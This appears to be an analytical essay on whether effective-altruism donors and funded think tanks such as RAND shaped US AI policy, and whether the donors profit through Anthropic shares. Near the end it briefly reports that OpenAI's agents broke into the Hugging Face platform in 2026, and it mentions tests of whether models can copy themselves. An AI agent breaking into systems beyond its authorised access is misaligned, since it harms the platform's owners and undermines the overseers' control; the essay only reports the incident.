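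Stretton's rule has many merits, but it is strict. Funders usually pay for expertise in subjects they care about, so the rule would keep many fellows, including those funded by technology companies, from working on the subjects they know best.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared the arrangement to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation.

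Zwetsloot's account of how Horizon began offers a more innocent explanation, and Open Philanthropy published its grant for the first fellows. Still, a legislator who met a "Horizon fellow" would not have learned the main donor's name from that title. Skaggs wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which would be a very small burden on Horizon.

It is less clear how independent Horizon had become by then. Zwetsloot told Politico that it operated separately from Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns away donors who want to influence specific policies, and the magazine named two other supporters. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave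 Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as a separate nonprofit. Horizon may well have made its own decisions, but it would have struggled to replace Good Ventures as a donor.

### How the scheme chose its fellows

Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Bordelon found a Google document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, stating that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term impacts. It also stated that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. By the time Bordelon wrote, this language was missing from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

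Open Philanthropy had used similar wording in its first call for applicants, which closed in September 2021, so the choice was deliberate. That call was for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, or with relevant experience or expertise.

The documents don't prove Zwetsloot wrong, because someone interested in catastrophic risk can study it and conclude that others exaggerate it. But people who choose to study a danger probably take it more seriously, on average, than other experts do. A scheme that recruits partly on interest can therefore end up with many fellows who share the funder's worries, even if nobody asks them what they believe. This selection effect is fairly mild if the hosts then choose freely among the candidates.

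Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" even before Horizon had its own legal entity. But under the terms of the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy would introduce candidates to hiring managers, and a fellowship could be renewed only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host agreed. Zwetsloot was running the project as a consultant and may have done all this himself, which would make Levine's statement true in practice, even though Open Philanthropy formally had a say in renewals.

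### Where the fellows have gone since

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon has had more than 50 fellows, up from its first 15, with placements in the House, the Senate, the Departments of State, Commerce and Health and Human Services, and several large think tanks. It also reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to present the programme favourably. The page is undated, so its total is best read as a minimum for 2026.

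In late 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also listed placements at the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. This pattern would be odd for a partisan operation, but it fits both an organisation that wants access to whoever is in power and one that simply sends experts to offices that ask for them.

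The same article gives better evidence than Politico did of what fellows worked on. Horizon's own profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her work as "supporting export controls". Another fellow studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them, and looked at whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology together. Both received offers to stay in government. Many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, so these fellows worked on a policy that mattered to people close to their funder.

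The article's most suggestive example is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. The act would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and legislators added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

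A fellow could easily have worked on it, and that would count as drafting. It would still be hard to say the fellow changed the outcome, because many national security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons. Concern about chip sales also extended beyond Banks's office. While he was hosting the fellow, his office worked with that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's business in China.

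Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct the fellows' work. A source close to Horizon said the fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI or oppose heavy regulation.

### CSET's alumni

CSET supplied people as well as research. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes both worked at CSET, where Horizon later placed fellows. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later held three posts in the Biden administration, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He was deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and also worked for the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

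Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only part of Matheny's career. He was already a senior figure in intelligence research, and Congress had appointed him to a national commission on AI in 2018, the year before Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET. The grant gave him an institution and a staff, and probably made him more prominent, but the Biden White House had plenty of other reasons to hire him.

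CSET also provided expert witnesses to Congress, including its executive director, Dewey Murdick, who testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI's long-term risks in September 2023. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed the harm AI was already doing. The match between grant and policy is closer at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy funded work there by the researcher Paul Scharre in 2020, and he later argued for licensing advanced AI. The think tank said it takes no institutional positions.

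The strongest evidence of donor-funded staff writing policy comes from RAND, where Matheny went next.

### Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. The plan was meant to persuade Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that the plan was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet.

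RAND confirmed the email. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was not final. That may be true, but 40 people who write laws had already seen the plan while the public had not. Advocates often circulate drafts this way. It was still lobbying in the everyday sense, whatever its legal status, and lobbying is easier to defend when people can read the proposal.

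Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to RAND in the same month, which makes the email look worse than it probably was. The grant probably did not lead to the plan, which was detailed and had already reached 40 offices by 19 April. Alstott and Matheny held their views before they joined RAND, and Open Philanthropy seems to have funded RAND partly because it liked those views.

Matheny also recommended licensing, in testimony to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott testified alongside Murdick before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The witnesses clearly affected him, although "underscored" suggests he was already frightened.

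Hiday said that RAND has strict rules to stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on its recommendations about AI. RAND does have safeguards, but some of the main ones did not cover the documents with the most direct path to policymakers. In a note to his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) explained that RAND puts its research publications through quality review and discloses who paid for them, but that testimony is not a research publication. The licensing plan was not a research publication either.

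### RAND and Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Shortly before that, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner.

Senator Ted Cruz later summarised a December Politico report on RAND's role in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to his summary, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which covers AI safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

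In both versions, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy helped the White House prepare the order. RAND therefore took part in drafting, which goes further than having access to officials. This doesn't establish how much of the final text depended on RAND, or whether the money had anything to do with it. The government has worked with RAND for 75 years, and RAND runs four federally funded research centres. Alstott and Matheny had also worked in the White House only a year or so earlier. Officials therefore had good reasons to call them that were unrelated to Moskovitz.

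Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND centre on biological threats and new technologies, complained to the technology news site VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about ordinary work. He said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Open Philanthropy had helped fund his centre and its report on how to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI system work. The order dealt with the same problem. Nevo said his centre had not known about the order, and that the order's provisions on weights had already appeared in voluntary commitments the White House announced months before the report.

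Nevo's point about timing is strong, at least for that provision. If the White House had already adopted the idea, the report can't have been its source. The point about timing doesn't cover Alstott, whose part in the drafting was separate.

### Does the order contain all six recommendations?

Cruz claimed in his letter that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. Both texts are public, and the table compares the order's full text (Federal Register, 2023) with what Alstott proposed six weeks earlier.

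| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for huge computations | Required owners to report clusters; told the Commerce Department to propose reports and identity checks for foreign customers of cloud services | Close on reporting, partial on customer checks, no duty to secure clusters |
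| Make developers protect the most powerful models from theft | Required developers to report what protection they had | Weaker |
| Have independent assessors review those models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report the results of safety tests | Much weaker |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | No general equivalent | Missing |
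| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, check their customers | Set up a framework to encourage screening, and told agencies to make it a condition of life-science funding | Weaker |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered screening in the same framework, with no such threshold | Weaker |

Cruz's claim is wrong. Five of the six subjects appear in the order, but only the reporting of large clusters comes close to the duty that Alstott recommended. The sixth, the safe harbour, is missing. The nearest thing to it is a far narrower health programme for collecting and learning from clinical errors that involve AI.

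The biggest difference is the power to stop a release. Alstott compared his third proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches and suggested that the government could hold back a model until its developer fixed the problems, which is close to licensing. The order required developers to tell the government about their models and any test results, but not to wait for permission. It based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defence. A full licensing system would probably have needed a new law from Congress.

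Some of the similarities are still striking. Alstott suggested applying his rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of the total computing used, and the order set its interim reporting threshold at the same number. This fits Politico's account of RAND's drafting, but the number could also have come from discussions that both RAND and the White House were following. RAND's drafts and the White House's earlier versions would be much better evidence, but neither seems to be public.

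The order is also a test of Deborah Raji's fear that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms. Besides Section 4, it has sections covering workers, privacy, discrimination in housing and hiring, and AI in criminal justice and public benefits. The Federal Register text directs officials to draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped write, when they set minimum safeguards for the government's use of AI. RAND's drafting clearly did not push his concerns out of the order, although much of the civil rights material directed agencies to produce reports and guidance, while Section 4 placed new reporting duties on companies.

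### What the two congressional inquiries found

Six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 December 2023. NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that the legislators were concerned about a planned partnership with RAND and criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process. NIST replied that it had not yet made any decisions.

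The letter itself was mostly about research quality. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, the legislators thought AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and had not faced enough outside criticism. They wanted NIST to award money openly and on scientific merit, and asked for a briefing.

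The legislators' request was sensible, and it raised a problem that gets less attention than the donors' motives. RAND had helped draft an order that gave NIST new work on AI safety, and then stood to receive some of the research money. That would be worrying even if no philanthropist had ever funded RAND. But the legislators were asking about a future award, and did not accuse Open Philanthropy of buying the order.

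Cruz did come close to that in his letter of 13 September 2024, where he called RAND's role in drafting the order "outsized" and told Matheny to explain it in detail. He also asked who at RAND had worked on the order, which former federal employees RAND had hired since then, and what federal money it had received for work on AI or misinformation. He gave RAND two weeks to reply.

The letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna finance Open Philanthropy, and the large grant in the record went from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. The error matters because it presents a foundation with its own beliefs as an agent of the industry, which makes the case look like ordinary regulatory capture. The letter's mention of Matheny's seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board was better founded.

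More broadly, Cruz argued that the order would enable censorship by letting officials decide what Americans could see, and he linked it to RAND's earlier government contracts on misinformation. Section 4 of the order gives this argument little support. Until NIST issued its guidance, developers had to report any tests of whether their models could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence "real or virtual events", or copy themselves. Only the item about influence has any obvious connection with speech, and reporting a test result to the government is very different from removing someone's opinions.

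Neither inquiry seems to have produced a finding against RAND or Open Philanthropy. A year after Cruz's letter, the Washington Examiner wrote again about RAND's influence on Biden's policy and mentioned no finding. Cruz was in the minority when he wrote, which limited what he could force RAND to hand over, but he became the committee's chairman in January 2025. The lack of a finding doesn't clear RAND, since investigators may have lost interest once the order was revoked. But without one, the letters only document suspicions and should not be cited as proof.

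### The British version of the charge

Critics made a similar charge in Britain in 2023, while Rishi Sunak's government was preparing to host an international AI safety summit. Politico reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI.

That sentence was the article's only mention of Britain, and it named no researcher, grant or rule. It describes these researchers' access to the government, but it can't show that donors paid for that access or that Britain would have chosen a different policy without them. Ministers who wanted advice on extreme risks from AI in 2023 also had few experts to choose from. Nevo made the same point about AI security, saying that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on it.

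### What became of the policies

Congress never enacted licensing, the critics' central example of a captured rule, although Altman, Matheny, Alstott, Scharre, Blumenthal and Hawley had all supported some form of it. If the donors meant to buy that rule, they failed. Their failure doesn't show that nobody tried, and a network can change what legislators discuss without getting a law passed.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties in Section 4, which only required companies to provide information. Those duties are the best candidate for a policy that donor-funded staff helped to change.

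Government oversight returned as an idea in a 2026 order, number 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models without requiring a licence or clearance before release. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Trump's officials were attacking effective altruists by name that September, so they are unlikely to have adopted these tasks as a favour to Moskovitz. More likely, AI had become powerful enough to worry the administration, even though it had little sympathy for the people who first warned about it.

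## Do the donors profit from the rules they favour?

The claim that the donors profit from AI rules rests mainly on one investment. Dustin Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, two years before researchers at think tanks he funded recommended licensing to Congress. The shares are now worth billions of dollars. He and Cari Tuna gave them to a nonprofit in 2025, but their spokesman will not name it.

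### Which ties still hold

Most of the donors' links to AI companies have ended, but critics tend to list past and current links together.

| Tie | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017, for three years | Ended |
| Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | 2017 to 2021 | Ended |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | Given to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025 |
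| Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | Until May 2024 | Ended |
| Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September to December 2023 | Ended |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Since 2017 | Continues |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | Since January 2025 | Continues |

The claim that the donors profit through OpenAI is now weak. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI the next year. The grant bought no shares, although the timing looks suspicious, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI. The couple later fell out with OpenAI's leaders, and a rule that helped OpenAI today would help Anthropic's main competitor.

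Muehlhauser's tie to Anthropic was the most troubling of those that have ended. As Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, he worked on grants to people who advise governments while sitting on the four-member board of Anthropic, which those governments might regulate. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but a director owes a duty to the company whether or not he owns shares in it. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy.

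Matheny served briefly on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who help choose the company's directors and own no shares. RAND said it had reviewed the seat for conflicts, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". But the timing was bad, because he was a trustee in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped draft and that placed reporting duties on companies like Anthropic. He left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Anthropic has since drawn other trustees from the same circles. In 2025 they included Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax data, lists a recent grant of $10.5 million from Good Ventures to the centre.

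Karnofsky's family has far more money at stake than any of these people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. Those of Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, were worth about $20 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. She and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave her with about $4 billion. She already owned a large part of Anthropic in 2023, when Congress was discussing licensing and Karnofsky was directing Open Philanthropy's AI strategy. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their engagement as early as 2017, but its conflict of interest remained until he left for Anthropic, a move that also gave critics an example of the revolving door.

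Another possible tie, which gets less attention, involves Divesh Makan. He, Moskovitz and Tuna were Good Ventures' only directors in its latest return on *Good Ventures Foundation*, a ProPublica page that publishes data from the foundation's tax filings. Makan appears to be the partner of that name at ICONIQ, an investment firm with a large investment in Anthropic. ICONIQ led a large funding round for the company in 2025, according to an announcement on Goldman Sachs's website. Good Ventures pays Makan nothing, and nobody has shown that he influences its AI grants.

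Two other donors, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the 2021 round that Moskovitz joined, and Bankman-Fried's FTX put in $500 million the following year. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its shares in 2024 to help repay creditors, so those shares no longer give any AI safety donor a financial interest in the company.

### Who owns Moskovitz's shares now?

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and was a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The New York Times described the transfer on the day of Anthropic's listing, in a story that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The story said only that the stake was worth "billions".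 Levine, now the couple's spokesman, declined to name the nonprofit.

Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), had already written in September that Moskovitz had put the shares into Good Ventures, that they had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. A private foundation has to list its investments in its Form 990-PF, so the claim should be easy to check.

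The returns don't settle it yet. The newest one on ProPublica covers the year to June 2024, which ended at least six months before the transfer. It shows assets of $7.94 billion, or $7.76 billion after liabilities. That is the value of the whole foundation before the shares moved, though it could be mistaken for Bass's number. Kindora shows an unlabelled $10.1 billion, which is probably total assets in the next return, but doesn't break it down by investment. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2026 was not due until November, so Bass could hardly have used it in September.

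More likely, he or somebody else scaled up the old estimate. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and $500 million was about 0.8% of that. In May 2026 they valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026), and 0.8% of that is $7.7 billion. The method is sensible but slightly overstates the stake, because issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. New money made up about 7% of Anthropic's value in the May round alone.

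The value rose again when Anthropic went public on 19 November at $1.5 trillion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives an offer price of $83 a share and a close of $88.91 the next day. A stake of 0.8% would have been worth $12 billion at the offer price. With some allowance for new shares, $10 billion is a reasonable guess if the nonprofit has sold nothing.

Bass was therefore roughly right about the size of the stake, and he may well be right about who owns it, since Good Ventures is the obvious place for the couple to put the shares. His claim that the shares make up most of its portfolio is weaker. If Good Ventures added $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares to its June 2024 assets, they would make up 49% of the total, or less if its other assets had grown. Either way, the portfolio would be highly concentrated. The couple could settle the question by naming the nonprofit, and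 their refusal is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's habit of publishing its grants.

### Bass's feedback loop

Bass argues that the stake has turned warnings about AI into a business. He says that Anthropic's chief executive proposed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an outside evaluator, and that METR depends on money from Good Ventures and so on Anthropic's success. Good Ventures money also supports the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. In his account, the journalists' warnings make the models seem powerful and build support for regulation, which gives evaluators more work and may protect Anthropic from competitors. This raises Anthropic's value, so the foundation gets richer and can pay for more evaluators and more warnings. Bass concludes that everyone in this circle needs Anthropic to survive, and he wants Congress to investigate.

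This is a better argument than pointing to personal connections, because it gives a mechanism that could work even if everyone involved were sincere. But the argument succeeds only if every step is true.

The claim about METR's funding is weak. Bass names no grant from Good Ventures to METR in his post, and METR is not among the recipients of the roughly 50 large grants that Kindora lists for the latest year, the smallest of which are about $1.5 million. Good Ventures may have given METR less than that, or supported it through another organisation, but neither would show that METR needs the money to survive. Bass also writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong even if the rest of his argument is right, because money from a donor who owns shares in Anthropic is not money from Anthropic. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's safety claims. Bass's claim about journalism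 is better supported, since Coefficient Giving openly funds journalism.

The charge also requires that warnings raise Anthropic's share price. They might, if customers who hear that a model is dangerous conclude that it is very capable. But warnings might also lead to lawsuits, new restrictions or a halt to development, which would hurt a company that sells AI. Anthropic's value rose by more than half between May and November 2026, but sales and technical progress could explain the rise on their own. Now that the shares trade every day, researchers can test whether warnings raise the price by comparing how Anthropic's shares and those of other technology companies move after major warnings.

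Moskovitz's own behaviour also fits the theory poorly. On the day of the listing, he told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". A shareholder who wanted a high price would be unlikely to say this then. Bass could answer that making a statement is easy, and that a famous investor's alarm is just the kind of publicity he means. But if both praise and criticism of Anthropic count as evidence for the loop, Moskovitz's statements can't test it.

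The step from share price to grants is the strongest in principle. US law requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Good Ventures spent $377 million on charitable purposes in the year to June 2024, just under 5% of its assets. If it now holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares, those shares alone would require it to spend about $500 million more a year. But the shares may not have funded much yet. Almost all the money that Coefficient Giving has directed so far came from the couple's Facebook fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving's AI grants began growing rapidly before the listing, when the shares were still hard to turn into cash. The stake may already have had some effect, because a foundation can spend other assets faster when it expects a windfall. But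 fast progress in AI is at least as good an explanation for the growth.

Finally, Bass exaggerates what would happen if Anthropic collapsed. Good Ventures had nearly $8 billion before the transfer, and *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the couple's fortune at $20 billion. Losing the shares would shrink budgets and might force some grantees to close, but the network would survive.

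So the dependence is real, but milder than Bass describes. His complaint that evaluators, donors and Anthropic's staff come from the same community doesn't require the loop, because people can go easy on their friends even if none of them owns shares.

### What the pledges change

Moskovitz promised in October 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He and Tuna still owned the shares for more than a year after that, so anyone who worried about a conflict during the debates over licensing and the executive order had to rely on his promise. The transfer in 2025 was a much stronger assurance, because a donor can't legally take back what he has given to a charity.

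Tax breaks are a possible exception to the claim that the couple gain nothing. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who donate listed shares can deduct the full market value from their income and avoid tax on the gain. But the couple gave their shares before the listing. If the recipient was a private foundation such as Good Ventures, they could generally deduct only what they had paid for the shares, which was a tiny part of their present value. They also avoided tax on the gain, but they gave away the gain itself, so the donation is very unlikely to have made them richer.

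The pledge leaves in place an interest in having more to give. Imagine a foundation with $10 billion in Anthropic shares and $10 billion in other assets, which spends 5% of the total each year. Its budget is $1 billion. If the shares double, the budget rises to $1.5 billion, and if they halve, it falls to $750 million. The founders' personal wealth doesn't change in either case, but a larger budget gives the staff more to spend and makes the grantees more likely to keep their jobs.

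For a committed altruist, this interest could be stronger than greed. Someone with $20 billion has little personal use for another billion, but if they believe a charity can save a life for $5,000, they would expect that billion to save 200,000 lives. Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the donors or their grantees. He is probably right about personal enrichment, but his reply leaves out the wish for more money to give away, a motive that effective altruists should understand especially well.

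Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem for its newer investments. It funds some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it promised to donate any equity it receives from them to a charity that distributes bed nets. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep the grantmaker's AI policy work "credibly independent".

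That is a good rule, but it covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments "going forward". Moskovitz bought the Anthropic shares himself in 2021, so as worded it doesn't cover them. If owning part of a small AI security company would make the policy work less credible, a stake of about $10 billion in Anthropic must damage its credibility far more. If Good Ventures has the shares, Coefficient Giving's main funder is doing what the new rule is meant to prevent.

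The rule also has a possible gap. Coefficient Giving already supports the Against Malaria Foundation, and announced in August that it was providing $212 million from Good Ventures for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the charity later received shares worth $50 million, Coefficient Giving could reduce its next grant by $50 million and spend that money on AI. The donated money would then in effect have returned to the donors. Nothing suggests that they plan this, and the charity stresses that the shares will not produce cash for some time. A promise not to reduce other grants would make the arrangement much more convincing.

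### Who gains from regulation?

Deborah Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, while Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would apply to companies that could easily afford them. Both can be right, because a rule can cost a large company more than a small one in total but less relative to its size.

Suppose a law costs every AI developer, regardless of size, $10 million a year for lawyers, safety tests and reports. The table shows the effect on three invented companies, first with no exemption and then with one for companies whose revenue is $500 million or less.

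| Invented company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | Nothing |
| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Giant | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, Raji is clearly right. The start-up would lose half its revenue, while the large company would hardly be affected. The large company would gain an advantage over its smaller competitors even if it had helped to write the law and disliked all of it.

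The exemption reverses this for the start-up, which now has an advantage over both others. But the challenger still pays about 80 times as much as the giant in proportion to its revenue. A company just below the threshold also has a small reason to stay there, since an extra dollar of sales could cost it $10 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a threshold of this kind and places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

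Levine's own argument relied on an exemption based on how dangerous the model is, rather than on the company's revenue. He said that start-ups and independent researchers need not face the rules "because they are building less dangerous systems". That test would exempt a start-up that builds a customer-service tool, but not one that tries to train a model as powerful as Anthropic's. A revenue test is easier on the second start-up, but it could leave a dangerous model outside the law because its developer has no sales yet. Legislators have to choose between protecting competition and covering every dangerous model, whether or not donors are involved.

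Paperwork is unlikely to stop anyone from competing with Anthropic. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, $10 million of paperwork adds 1%. Chips, electricity and researchers are much bigger obstacles. This is the best point in Levine's favour, but it applies better to reporting laws than to licensing. A company that needs a licence may have to wait for it. An established developer can keep selling its existing models during a six-month review, while a new one may have nothing to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who can work on "risky" AI would give the leading companies an advantage, which seems right for a slow or unpredictable licensing system.

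If such a rule raised Anthropic's value by 1%, a $10 billion stake held by the donors would gain $100 million. Nearly all the rest of the gain would go to other shareholders. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the founders, early employees, Amazon and Google among the main winners. Coefficient Giving's AI programme would be a very poor investment strategy, because its commitments for 2026 exceed $1 billion and would have to raise Anthropic's value by more than 10% for the gain on that stake to cover them.

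A sceptic can fairly answer that most of this money pays for technical research, and that policy work is cheap. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on the first Horizon fellows, which a 0.03% rise in the stake's present value would cover. The donors therefore can't dismiss the conflict by calling their financial interest too small to matter. But these sums don't show that anyone weighed the grants against the possible gain, and in 2022 nobody could have known what the shares would be worth.

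Critics who want to show that the donors profit from a rule would probably have a stronger case with limits on selling advanced chips to China than with licensing. These limits have a clearer commercial benefit for Anthropic, because they slow down Chinese laboratories whose freely downloadable models compete with its own. Unlike licensing, they already exist, and Horizon fellows have worked on them. But they also reduce sales for American chipmakers, and many officials with no connection to the donors support them for military reasons. Critics would still need to separate the effect of a few fellows from that of the whole national security establishment.

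Moskovitz has asked for a slowdown, which an investor trying to protect a stake in Anthropic would have little reason to want. If stricter rules delayed Anthropic's next models and reduced its value by 10%, a $10 billion stake would lose $1 billion. The company needs very fast growth to justify its $1.5 trillion valuation, although a slowdown could conceivably help the leading companies by preserving their lead.

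### Which came first, the beliefs or the shares?

Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015 and made its first grant to CSET in 2019. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Shares in Anthropic can't have caused beliefs that the donors were already spending tens of millions of dollars on, and this is the best evidence against the idea that the whole programme is a cover for an investment. The dates also support what Moskovitz told Politico, that the investment had the same motive as the nonprofit work, a wish to deal with safety and security as powerful AI reached the market.

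They support him only about how it began. A doctor may recommend a drug for good reasons, later buy shares in its manufacturer, and then become slower to notice side effects. The campaign for licensing and the executive order both date from 2023, two years after the investment, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in 2025. During those years the donors had both a sincere belief and a financial interest, and the two often aligned, so nobody can separate them by dates alone.

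Whether the donors profit also depends on the rest of their portfolio. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI. If he or Good Ventures still owns a lot of Meta shares, a rule that helped Anthropic at Meta's expense might cost them as much as it earned. Critics seldom count these shares, though the donors have not made it easy to do so.

### Safety budgets and AI share prices

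The problem of dependence is growing well beyond one couple's shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. If even a modest part of this money goes to AI safety, it could exceed everything Open Philanthropy ever spent on the subject.

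TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is "becoming a derivative" of the same companies' valuations. Its example is Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. The conflict here is odder than the one Bass describes. If Redwood's money came from somebody with a stake in Anthropic, that funder would benefit from a report that made OpenAI look bad. Nobody has shown that this affected the findings, and OpenAI had invited the investigators.

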